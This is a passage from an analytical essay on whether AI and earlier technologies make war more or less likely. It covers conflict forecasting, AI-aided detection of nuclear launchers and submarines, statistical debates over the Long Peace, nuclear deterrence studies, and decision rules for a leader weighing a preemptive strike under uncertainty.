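Conflict forecasts can easily score well on average because few countries move between war and peace in any given month. If 2 of 190 do, a forecast of no change for every country would be correct for about 99 per cent of them, but it would miss both changes, the only cases in which a warning would have been useful. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh used more than four million newspaper articles to forecast conflict. They stress that outbreaks in previously peaceful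 countries are hard to predict because they are rare. Wars between states are rarer still, so researchers have few cases on which to train or test a model.

Some forecasting results are encouraging. In *Early warning signals for war in the news* (2014), Thomas Chadefaux built a weekly index of tension from a century of newspapers. He reported that, using only information available at the time, he could predict the onset of a war within the next few months with up to 85 per cent confidence. Pruet and colleagues write that AI systems can now forecast world events in general about as accurately as experts, but their claim is not specific to the outbreak of war.

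Even a sound forecast may not justify an expensive response. Suppose a system correctly puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent, ten times the usual level, and a war would do the threatened state 0.3 in damage. Mobilising its army would cost 0.02 and halve the damage. That saves only 0.015 on average, which is less than the cost even before counting the danger that the rival mobilises in reply. Sending an envoy for 0.001 would be worthwhile even if it only cut the chance of war from 10 to 8 per cent, because that saves 0.006 on average. Mueller and Rauh reach a similar conclusion with a simple cost model, in which early intervention saves money even when it is not very effective.

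Leaders would also struggle to learn whether the system was reliable. If it gave twenty such warnings and stated the risk correctly each time, there would still be a 39 per cent chance of one war or none, which is what they would expect from a system whose estimates were twice the true risk. If envoys prevented some of the wars, the forecasts would look even less accurate.

### Testing an offer before making it

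A government could also use AI to estimate how a rival would respond to an offer. The Belfer Center discusses a system that could precisely predict the outcome of a confrontation, but only as a hypothetical. Pruet and colleagues consider whether AI might one day use other evidence about the members of a foreign cabinet to infer roughly what they said in private. This would give a negotiator information that a rival has reason to hide.

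But more information does not always make war less likely. In the earlier example, B did not know whether A was resolute and would refuse anything below 0.4, or reluctant and would settle for 0.2. B made the low offer only if it thought A was more likely to be reluctant than resolute. Now suppose B has an AI tool that identifies A's type correctly 80 per cent of the time.

| B's initial belief that A is reluctant | Chance of war without the tool | Chance of war with the tool |
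|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 8% |
| 40% | 0% | 12% |

In the first case B would have gambled anyway, and the tool usually shows when the gamble would fail. In the second case B would have avoided war altogether by making the generous offer. With the tool, it makes the low offer whenever A appears reluctant, even though A is sometimes resolute. B gains on average in both cases, so it would want the tool even when the tool made war more likely. A perfect tool would prevent war in both cases, but a reluctant A would have good reason to deceive the tool.

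### Finding missiles and submarines

The same sensors that reveal an army massing on a border can reveal the weapons a state depends on for retaliation. Satellites calmed fears of a missile gap during the Cold War, but they also helped American planners choose targets. Aaron Bateman's *Hunting the Red Bear*, which the Space Policy Institute announced in 2024, uses declassified documents to trace how reconnaissance contributed to more flexible American plans for conventional and nuclear targeting late in the Cold War.

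A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Russia and China keep some of their missiles on large trucks, which they move between sites and hide under bridges or in tunnels. Most nuclear powers also rely on submarines. To disarm such a state, an attacker would have to find nearly all of these weapons and destroy them at almost the same time.

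AI could shorten the search for truck-mounted missile launchers. Suppose a launcher drives at 50 kilometres an hour, analysts need 30 minutes to find it in a satellite image, and a missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 50 kilometres of where it was photographed, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. If AI did the analysts' work almost instantly, the area would shrink to about 2,000 square kilometres, and the attacker would need about a quarter as many warheads to cover it. But if the launcher drove twice as fast, the area would return to its original size.

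Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and distorts sound. Winter-Levy says that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up wakes on the surface. Pruet and colleagues offer an illustrative scenario, not a forecast, in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The last of twelve new American submarines would then be obsolete before its first patrol. They note that better superconductors would make magnetic sensors more practical, but that nobody has confirmed an AI breakthrough in that field.

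### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Like Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) that a disarming strike will remain extremely difficult. A defender can build decoys, cover roads with netting, jam sensors and feed false information to the attacker's AI. Most of these measures require less advanced technology than the attacker's. Some command bunkers in China, Russia and the United States are at least 700 metres underground, so finding them does little to help an attacker destroy them. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the government has been destroyed.

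The attacker also needs an almost perfect result. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it should expect five to survive, and its chance of destroying them all is below 1 per cent. Even at 99 per cent for each launcher, that chance is only 37 per cent. These figures assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but a decoy that works against an AI system once may work many times, so the attacker could miss much of the arsenal at once.

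Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports his view that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" by making military deception more effective.

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, disagrees. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that cost rather than physics has so far prevented a disarming strike. He forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar and laser satellites to detect submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to shoot down any missiles that survived. Its rival could add missiles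 and submarines, but each would cost more than the leader would spend to counter it.

Pimpale's figures do not quite support this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, until the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold to $100,000. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two cost the same. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, so most of the remaining saving would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. Pimpale expects those savings too, but they are much less certain.

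The dispute depends largely on whether defenders can adapt as fast as AI improves, and in the past they have not always kept up with better surveillance. Winter-Levy points out that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, yet the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. Rapid AI progress could leave defenders further behind, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this would change their assessment.

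### How fear for the arsenal raises the risk

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect uncertainty to be dangerous well before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. A government that believes its missiles are easier to find may build more warheads, move its launchers faster, and let launch crews decide when to fire so that they need fewer radio messages. Each step helps the arsenal survive but also makes an accident more likely. If each of 100 crews had a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing without authority in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 1 per cent. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most about states with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan.

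The government may also decide to launch on less evidence. Suppose its leader counts firing on a false alarm as a loss of 1, and waiting too long during a real attack as a loss of L. Firing is the better choice if the chance that the attack is real exceeds 1 / (1 + L). If most of the arsenal would survive, L might be only 0.05, and the leader should wait unless that chance is above about 95 per cent. If the attack would destroy nearly everything, L might be 1, and the threshold is 50 per cent. In the earlier example, a single alarm during a severe crisis meant a 91 per cent chance of attack, so a leader with a vulnerable arsenal would fire, while one with a secure arsenal would wait for a second sensor.

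Pimpale agrees about this danger. He expects that, before any of the new systems are complete, states will enlarge their arsenals, shorten their decision times and rely more on launching at the first warning. Both sides of the dispute expect this reaction, which makes it the safest of their predictions, although it rests on reasoning and Cold War precedent, not on observed reactions to AI. It could also occur when the searching state does not intend to attack, because a country that improves its sensors only to watch for mobilisation may still frighten a rival whose launchers appear in the same images.

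### When transparency calms

Egypt and Israel both accepted surveillance under an agreement of 1975, two years after the surprise attack across the Suez Canal. American staff operated sensors near the main passes through the Sinai desert, and Egypt and Israel each had a surveillance station. The United States also photographed the area from aircraft and gave the results to both countries, which signed a peace treaty in 1979. American aid and losses in earlier wars also help to explain the peace, but the sensors gave each army a reason not to mobilise whenever the other held an exercise.

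Egypt and Israel both received the photographs. If only Israel had received them, Egypt would have had to worry about what Israel might do with them. This fits Early and Gartzke's finding that satellites reduced serious disputes most when both states had them. At least 25 countries had their own remote-sensing satellites by 2021 and others can buy commercial images, so it could become more common for both sides to have such access. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, add that private organisations can now publish information that only governments once controlled. Publication can expose a false claim about a rival's forces, but it may also make it harder for two governments to quietly ignore an incident.

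Each side also knew that the other was watching. A sensor can deter a potential attacker only if the attacker knows about it. AI makes such knowledge harder to get, because a state can greatly improve its analysis of existing images without launching anything that others would notice. Winter-Levy warns that a rival might not realise that its launchers had become easier to find, and so would not protect them. If it wrongly suspected a breakthrough, it might take dangerous and needless precautions. By contrast, a network of sensors across an ocean would be visible, and the rival would have years to respond.

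Finally, the Sinai sensors were there to detect columns of vehicles, and neither side could have used them to destroy the other's army in a single strike. States can also share information about their nuclear forces without enabling such a strike if they reveal numbers but not current positions. A submarine, for example, is easy to count in port but very hard to find at sea. A treaty inspector needs to know how many launchers a state has, and a month-old count is often good enough, while an attacker needs locations that are only minutes old. As AI interprets images faster, surveillance systems built for inspection become more useful for attack.

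## What the historical record shows

Researchers have tried to measure the effect on war directly for only a few technologies, including reconnaissance satellites. For most others, the record contains only what people expected at the time and a count of the wars that followed. The last two centuries brought railways, machine guns, aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers. If new technology in itself made war more or less frequent, one might expect the count of wars to show it.

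### Failed predictions

Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, came to hope that his work would make war so horrifying that the world would ban it. Hiram Maxim, who invented the first practical single-barrelled machine gun, held similar views, according to The Diplomat's *Alfred Nobel, Technology, and the End of War*. Maxim lived to see the destruction machine guns caused in the First World War.

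A costlier war widens the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting, but this can help prevent war only if leaders foresee the cost. In 1898 the Polish banker Ivan Bloch predicted that modern rifles and artillery would drive armies into trenches and exhaust whole economies, and he concluded that war between great powers had become suicidal. He was wrong to think governments would therefore avoid it. They went to war in 1914, and the fighting went much as he had predicted.

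Other optimists trusted progress in general. The English historian Henry Buckle wrote in 1858 that war was "steadily declining", and pointed to the nearly forty years of peace before the recent fighting. Within 13 years the United States had fought its civil war, and Prussia had fought Denmark, Austria and France. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of prediction methods, quotes Buckle to warn against inferring too much from a quiet period.

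Pessimistic predictions have also been wrong. In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow warned that if the nuclear arms race continued, some of the bombs would certainly go off within ten years. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Fooled by Belligerence*, recalls forecasts that a nuclear terrorist attack was highly probable by 1990, 2000, 2005 and 2010.

The Diplomat suggests that optimists, who once hoped weapons would make war too terrible to start, now hope for wars that do little harm. Their hope changed because recent advances have mostly increased weapons' speed and accuracy. The newer hope is more dangerous, since it narrows the bargaining range.

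The Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld thinks all such forecasts give technology too much credit. In FPRI's *War and Technology*, he argues that technology plays no greater part in shaping war now than it did in the past. He says that enemies copy any weapon that works, and that morale and cohesion also matter. By his count, the United States fought four major wars with superior equipment between 1945 and the late 2000s and clearly won only one. His one exception is nuclear weapons, which he believes have ended large wars between the countries that own them. His essay argues from examples and contains no statistics. It also deals mainly with how armies fight and what war can achieve, so he could be right about both even if technology has changed how often wars start.

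### Whether war has declined

Pinker made the best-known case for decline in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). His claim about war is narrower than many of his critics suppose and concerns the Long Peace, the historian John Lewis Gaddis's term for the near-disappearance after 1945 of wars between great powers and between developed states. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, he credits democracy, trade and a general belief that war has become illegitimate, a list that does not include weapons.

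Pinker gives several reasons to think the peace is more than luck. Wars between such states fell almost to zero, states largely stopped conquering territory, conscription and military spending as a share of the economy both declined, and rich countries stopped even planning for war with one another. Some of this evidence has weakened since he wrote. He thought a Russian invasion of Europe had become less likely, but Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and several European countries have brought back conscription. One invasion does not refute a claim about odds, and Pinker never said major war was impossible.

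Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tested the idea that war has declined on 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. They found that a few enormous wars account for so much of the killing that the average toll of past wars is a poor guide to the next one. They estimate that the true average is at least one and a half times the recorded one. Wars with more than 5 million casualties occurred about 93 years apart on average. If such wars occur at random, a 60-year period has about a 52 per cent chance of containing none, so their absence since the 1950s is unremarkable.

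That result depends partly on the method used to compare wars from different centuries. Pinker measures deaths as a share of the world's population. On that scale, a war that killed 1 million people when 400 million were alive counts as 18 million deaths at the 2015 population. This raises the adjusted death tolls of ancient wars, so the average gap between wars that killed at least 5 million falls to 35 years, and the chance of 60 years without one drops to about 18 per cent. That is still not rare enough to prove a change. Cirillo and Taleb conclude in their text that the data are "not in favor (nor against)" a change, although in their abstract they make the stronger claim that all their findings go against the Long Peace.

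The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more pessimistic. In *Only the Dead* (2019) he examined several measures of war over 200 years and found no long-term decline. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his finding that, apart from jumps during the world wars, the typical rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half. He also found that small wars are as likely as ever to grow into huge ones. He estimated that if the world keeps fighting 50 wars a century, there is about a 13 per cent chance that one of them in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 per cent of humanity in battle, according to Mershon Center's *What’s preventing the next world war?* (2019).

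The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* reports that Braumoeller counted an average of two wars per century that engulfed the whole international system, or a 2 per cent chance each year. At that rate, there is about a 24 per cent chance of going 70 years without one by luck. The chance falls to 5 per cent, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only after about 150 years. This matches Braumoeller's estimate of how long a peace must last to be evidence that such wars have become less likely.

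### How long the peace would have to last

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, makes a more detailed estimate, and his *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) explains the method at greater length. Clauset studied all 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War dataset, which includes a war if it killed at least 1,000 soldiers. He classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. His result covers wars between any states, though people sometimes cite it as an estimate about peace between great powers.

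| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset asked how often chance alone would produce the lull after 1940. He simulated many histories, keeping each war's actual start date but drawing its size at random from the list of actual sizes, so that a war in 1850 was as likely to be enormous as a war in 1950. In 62 per cent of these histories, some stretch of at least 64 years had five or fewer large wars. About 11 per cent contained a burst as violent as 1914–1939.

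The 62 per cent is the chance of such a lull anywhere in the record. The chance of one in a particular period is lower. If 24 large wars fell at random over 181 years, a given stretch of 64 years would have five or fewer about 10 per cent of the time. If wars had continued at the rate of 1823–1939, the chance of five or fewer would have been about 6 per cent. That is close to the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, but the comparison makes the peace look more unusual than it was, because scholars chose the 1940s as the dividing line after seeing how violent the preceding decades had been.

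Clauset projected the lull forward by assuming one large war every 12.8 years. The lull had to continue for about 100 years beyond 2003 before 95 per cent of the simulated histories had more large wars than it did. In Nautilus he gave the range as 100 to 140 years, and said that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten it. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, that point would have come only a few decades sooner. Russia's war against Ukraine has since passed the threshold for a large war.

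Clauset claims only that a dramatic change after 1945 would have shown up, which leaves room for a smaller one. If the odds are constant, any hundred-year period has a 43 per cent chance of a war that kills at least as many soldiers as the Second World War. Braumoeller used the same dataset, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two separate sources would be.

Other statisticians have found a change in almost the same set of wars. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked for a change-point, the year at which splitting the series in two fits the data best. They modelled wars of every size, not just the largest, and put the change at 1950. An earlier analysis by Hjort and Cunen had favoured 1965, a date that Cunen admitted was not "bomb-proof", according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. The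 difference matters when crediting a technology with the change, because the atomic bomb is a natural candidate for 1950 but a less obvious one for 1965, when Washington and Moscow had possessed it for many years. Statisticians have not settled the question, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) still asks whether anyone can identify a change-point, and how precisely.

Pinker and Clauset could both be right. Clauset suggests that Europe may have grown more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, which would leave the world total unchanged.

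He calls the stability of that total "a profound mystery", given how much technology, trade, population and the number of states changed over the same years. One explanation is that technology has little effect on war. Another is that some inventions made war more likely and others less. Ninety-five wars may also be too few to reveal even a sizeable effect.

The number of wars may also be the wrong measure. The median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed more than 16 million. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses yearly death tolls from 1946 to 2008 to examine how wars become so large. A war's length explained little of its size, and the largest wars were ones that escalated. From one year to the next, a tenfold rise in deaths was about as likely as a tenfold fall. Very large civil wars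 tended to become less deadly, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating. A technology that left the number of wars unchanged but made each slightly more likely to escalate could therefore add far more deaths than one that caused several small wars.

### The count for 2025

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts a conflict involving a government as active if it causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a year. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 such conflicts in 2025, the most in figures going back to 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. These included the wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and Israel. Thirteen conflicts, the most since 1992, passed 1,000 battle deaths, UCDP's threshold for a war.

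UCDP estimates that organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) gives more than 255,000 from the same database, so even recent totals are uncertain by several per cent. The war in Ukraine caused at least 94,700 deaths, about 62 per cent of all battle deaths worldwide. Attacks on civilians by governments and armed groups killed another 76,500, more than five times as many as in 2024, mainly because of massacres in Sudan after a paramilitary force captured the city of El Fasher.

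These numbers make it unreasonable to assume a steady decline, but they are poor evidence about technology. There are far more states than in 1946, so more governments can have a conflict. The deaths also came from very different kinds of violence. Drones and artillery did much of the killing in Ukraine, while in El Fasher armed men murdered defenseless people. And if Clauset is right that the underlying odds have hardly moved, a sharp rise over two years should be expected now and then.

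### Nuclear weapons and the wars that did not happen

Scholars have studied nuclear weapons more closely than any other technology in this debate. In *Technology and War*, the historian Alex Roland credits them with an 82 per cent fall in war deaths between 1950 and 1995. The size of the fall depends heavily on the starting year, because the Korean War began in 1950. The timing also fits other explanations, such as American alliances and the memory of two world wars.

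Comparing pairs of states gives a better test. Robert Rauchhaus did this in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) and found that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons. Taken literally, his estimate made war about 2.7 million times less likely. A number like that arises when the data contain no wars between nuclear powers. The model can then always fit slightly better by lowering the estimated risk further, so the size of the estimate means almost nothing.

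Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller revisited the question with more suitable methods in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). They found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states, and that there was no significant difference in how likely they were to have minor clashes. When only one side had nuclear weapons, minor clashes were more common but wars were not. Bell and Miller think this is because a state with a new arsenal takes an interest in more places and disputes.

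Their result does not show that nuclear deterrence fails. Suppose the observation periods for all pairs of nuclear states add up to 1,000 years, and similar pairs without the weapons would fight once in 500 years on average. If the weapons had no effect, we would expect two wars, but there would still be a 13 per cent chance of seeing none. With so few expected wars, even a strong effect can easily fail a significance test.

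States that build nuclear weapons tend to have dangerous enemies, so a simple comparison may make the weapons appear to cause disputes that came before them. In *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes* (2009), Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo therefore modelled the decision to acquire the weapons and separated it from their effect. They found that nuclear weapons raised a state's diplomatic standing without much changing how often it fought. The bargaining model predicts this result for a change in strength that both sides can see.

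Nuclear weapons may also make small wars more attractive. When secure arsenals make nuclear war less likely, they can remove a state's reason not to start a limited war. Glenn Snyder described this possibility, now known as the stability-instability paradox, in 1965. Suppose a limited attack would bring a state a benefit of 0.1 and losses of 0.04, but might set off a nuclear war with losses of 5. If the chance of nuclear war is 3 per cent, the attack leaves the state 0.09 worse off on average, and a sensible leader would not launch it. If both sides' arsenals are so secure that the chance is only 0.5 per cent, the attack leaves the state 0.035 better off on average.

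India and Pakistan are the standard example. Both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the next year Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near the town of Kargil. The fighting killed about a thousand soldiers, possibly more, but India kept its forces on its own side of the line. The two countries fought again in 2025 and stopped within days. Rauchhaus reported that pairs of nuclear-armed states had more low-level disputes, which supports the paradox, but Bell and Miller did not find this after changing the method. Support for the paradox therefore comes more from its logic and a few cases than from statistics.

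Luck may partly explain the peace. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyer crews dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the exhausted captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him, though other accounts question how close the Soviet crew came to firing. Lieutenant Colonel Petrov's false alarm came 21 years later.

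Two rival powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and the absence of nuclear war since then puts only a loose limit on how dangerous those years were. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 46 per cent chance of avoiding it for all 77 years. Only annual risks above roughly 4 per cent, which would itself be a terrible risk, are hard to reconcile with what happened.

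### Phones and radio in civil wars

Conflicts within states are more common than wars between them and vary from one district to the next, so researchers can compare places that have a technology with nearby places that do not. Studies of communication technology have made such comparisons and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Technology and Collective Action* (2013), Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach divided Africa into a grid of squares about 55 kilometres wide and compared mobile phone coverage in 2007 with organised violence in 2008. Violence was substantially more likely in squares with coverage. They attribute this to phones helping rebels recruit, coordinate and monitor one another.

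Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann studied Iraq between 2004 and 2009 in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015). As the mobile network spread, insurgent violence fell, both across whole districts and around new towers. Insurgents could also use phones to coordinate. But civilians could now report roadside bombs from home, without neighbours seeing them go to a police station, and American forces could intercept and trace calls.

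The phones were much the same in both studies, so the results probably differ because of who could exploit the technology. Coalition forces in Iraq had the equipment to listen in on calls and troops ready to act on a tip within hours. Many African governments had neither in their remote provinces, so the rebels got most of the benefit.

Some of the difference may also come from how researchers learn about violence. Pierskalla and Hollenbach's data came largely from news reports, and reporters hear about more attacks where witnesses have phones. Suppose violence occurs in 4 per cent of squares, with or without phone coverage, but the press reports three quarters of the cases in squares with coverage and half of those in squares without. The recorded rates would be 3 and 2 per cent, so phones would seem to raise violence by half even though they had no effect. Weidmann later compared press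 reports with military records from Afghanistan and found this bias. The Iraq study used military records of attacks, which depend less on whether witnesses have phones.

The effect of radio depends mostly on what is broadcast. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the station RTLM urged its listeners to attack the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the station's effect by comparing villages' radio reception with later prosecutions. Reception depended partly on whether hills blocked the signal, which has no obvious connection with how much villagers already hated their neighbours. He attributed about 10 per cent of participation in the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Much of the increase in killing by militias took place in villages near those with reception, which suggests that participation spread from one village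 to the next.

*The Reach of Radio* (2020), by Alex Armand, Paul Atwell and Joseph Gomes, used the same method and found that radio reduced violence. It examined stations in central Africa that urged fighters of the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, to come home. More fighters defected and fewer people died where the signal was stronger.

Both radio studies make a strong case that they measured a causal effect, because reception depended on hills, which conflict could not have changed. Their opposite results are therefore hard to attribute to poor data. The people who control a transmitter choose what it broadcasts, so an average effect of radio on conflict would have little meaning.

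### Why no single answer follows

No comparable experiment exists for war between great powers, and such wars have been too rare to make up for the lack of one. Even counting all large wars between states, there are too few. In Clauset's data, they occurred every 6.2 years on average before 1940. If a technology had halved that rate, one would expect about five large wars over the next 64 years instead of ten, but chance variation is so large that a standard test would detect the improvement only about 41 per cent of the time. A single invention probably has a much smaller effect.

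Technologies also arrive alongside political change. Within a few years of 1945 the world acquired nuclear weapons, the United Nations, two opposed alliances and dozens of newly independent states. Braumoeller gives much of the credit for peace in Europe and North America to the Western international order. He thinks such orders keep the peace among their own members but make war with rival orders more likely. Because nuclear weapons and the Western order appeared in the same decade, counting wars cannot separate their effects on peace. Historians can look for documents where leaders explain why they held back, but leaders have reasons to describe their motives selectively.

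States also acquire weapons because they expect to need them, a problem Gartzke and Jo tried to correct for. Suppose pairs of hostile neighbours have a 5 per cent chance of war each year and friendly pairs have a 0.5 per cent chance. The hostile pairs buy a new defensive weapon that halves their risk to 2.5 per cent. An observer will find that the armed pairs fight five times as often as the unarmed ones, and may conclude that the weapon causes war. Anyone who tries to measure the effect of military AI will face the same problem, because the governments adopting it fastest include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel.

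Finally, a count of wars leaves out the crises that nearly became wars. Ten crises that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of war would almost certainly pass without one. Ten crises that each had a 1 in 20 chance would also do so about 60 per cent of the time, so a dataset of wars could show zero in either case. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply this reasoning to the Cold War's proxy conflicts, in which the superpowers backed opposite sides in other countries. None of these conflicts led to a war between great powers, which the paper attributes to successful, and sometimes barely successful, management rather than to low risk. That management depended on direct contact between Washington and Moscow, on red lines that each side recognised, and on having hours to make a decision. If AI shortens those hours to minutes, the Cold War record gives much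 less reason to expect that future proxy conflicts will also end without a great-power war.

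## How to decide when the odds are unknown

If the record of past wars fits both a low risk and a high one, a leader in a crisis cannot use it to judge how likely an attack is. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). People face risk when they know the probabilities, as a casino does at roulette, or can estimate them closely, as an insurer does from thousands of similar houses. They face uncertainty when they have no such group of similar cases. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that the prospect of a European war was uncertain in this sense, because nobody had a scientific basis for calculating its probability.

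*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses a wider term, "deep uncertainty", for cases where people do not know, or cannot agree on, how causes lead to effects, what probabilities to assign, or how to value the results. The debate about AI and war involves all three. Analysts dispute whether faster analysis gives leaders more time or tempts them to launch sooner. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to decades later. Two governments would also disagree about how many lives a province is worth.

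### Four rules and one decision

Suppose a leader sees signs that a rival is preparing an attack. The leader can strike now or wait, and the threat may be real or false. The table gives the leader's loss for each combination, in arbitrary units.

| | Threat is real | Threat is false |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 20 | 100 |
| Wait | 60 | 0 |

If the leader strikes, the loss is still 20 when the threat is real, because the rival will hit back with whatever survives, and 100 when the threat is false, because the leader has started a needless war.

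The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the smaller expected loss, which is the average of its possible losses weighted by their probabilities. If p is the chance that the threat is real, the expected loss is 20p + 100(1 − p) from striking and 60p from waiting. Striking is better only if p is above 100/140, or about 71 per cent.

Two other rules need no probability. A leader who minimises the worst possible loss waits, because the loss could reach 100 after a strike but only 60 after waiting. A leader who minimises the worst possible regret looks at how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice in the same circumstances. If the threat is real, waiting leads to a loss of 60 and striking to a loss of 20, so the regret from waiting is 40. If the threat is false, striking leads to a loss of 100 and waiting to no loss, so the regret from striking is 100. This leader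 also waits, because the regret from waiting is smaller.

Now suppose the rival's attack would do far more damage, so that waiting when the threat is real costs 150 instead of 60.

| | Waiting for a real attack costs 60 | Waiting for a real attack costs 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss favours striking above | 71% | 43% |
| Worst loss: strike / wait | 100 / 60 | 100 / 150 |
| Worst regret: strike / wait | 100 / 40 | 100 / 130 |
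| Choice under the worst-loss and worst-regret rules | Wait | Strike |

Caution therefore does not always mean waiting. The evidence about the rival is the same in both columns; only the estimated damage differs. An adviser who wanted a strike could get the same result by exaggerating the damage as by exaggerating the evidence.

Minimising the worst loss ignores how likely that loss is. At the higher damage, it favours a strike even if the chance of a real threat is only 1 per cent, although the expected loss is then about 99 from striking and 1.5 from waiting. Minimising the worst regret leads to the same absurd choice. With two options and two possible states of the world, it always gives the same answer as minimising expected loss at even odds, so using it amounts to assuming even odds without saying so. The two rules can also disagree. If waiting for a real attack costs 110, a leader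 who minimises the worst loss strikes, while one who minimises the worst regret waits.

Expected loss accounts for likelihood, but it depends on an estimate of that likelihood, which may be poor. Advisers as overconfident as the officials Friedman surveyed could easily put the probability of a threat above the 71 per cent threshold when the true probability was below it.

The decision also depends on how much a later loss counts today. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) objects that results can change greatly with the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists mark down future losses. He cites a calculation that, at 5 per cent, losing all of Denmark's real estate, worth about $238 billion, in 500 years' time would count as a loss of $6 today. Preventive war raises the same difficulty, since its costs come now and the feared attack may be decades away. A loss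 of 150 in 20 years counts as about 57 today at 5 per cent and about 123 at 1 per cent. The threshold for striking the same rival is therefore 73 per cent at the higher rate and 49 per cent at the lower.

A leader often needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If advisers' estimates range from 20 to 60 per cent, waiting is the better choice at the lower level of damage whichever estimate is right, so the leader need not settle the dispute. At the higher level, the threshold of 43 per cent falls within that range, so the better choice depends on which advisers are right.

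*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two justifications for pessimism when the odds are unknown. The first is ambiguity aversion, which means that people who cannot settle on a probability decide as if it were unfavourable. The second is giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known.

A leader who is averse to ambiguity may strike simply because estimates of the probability of an attack have become less precise. Such a leader compares the worst expected loss from each choice, which for striking comes at the lowest estimate and for waiting at the highest. Suppose waiting brings a loss of 150 if an attack is really coming. If the estimates run from 35 to 45 per cent, the worst expected loss is 72 from striking and 67.5 from waiting, so the leader waits. If they run from 20 to 60 per cent, the two losses become 84 and 90, and the leader strikes,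 although the middle of the range is still 40 per cent. Bas and Schub found that uncertainty about the outcome of war is associated with less conflict, but uncertainty about whether an attack is coming can have the opposite effect.

### Plans that survive many futures

Analysts who use robust decision-making look for a choice that does tolerably well in many possible futures, rather than the best choice for the most likely one. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends this method for problems where conventional analysis, which starts from a prediction, is not enough.

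The method usually begins with adding options. Our leader could disperse the army so that an attack would destroy less of it, and could demand an explanation from the rival.

| | Threat is false | Real, limited attack | Real, severe attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 150 |
| Disperse and ask | 10 | 40 | 70 |

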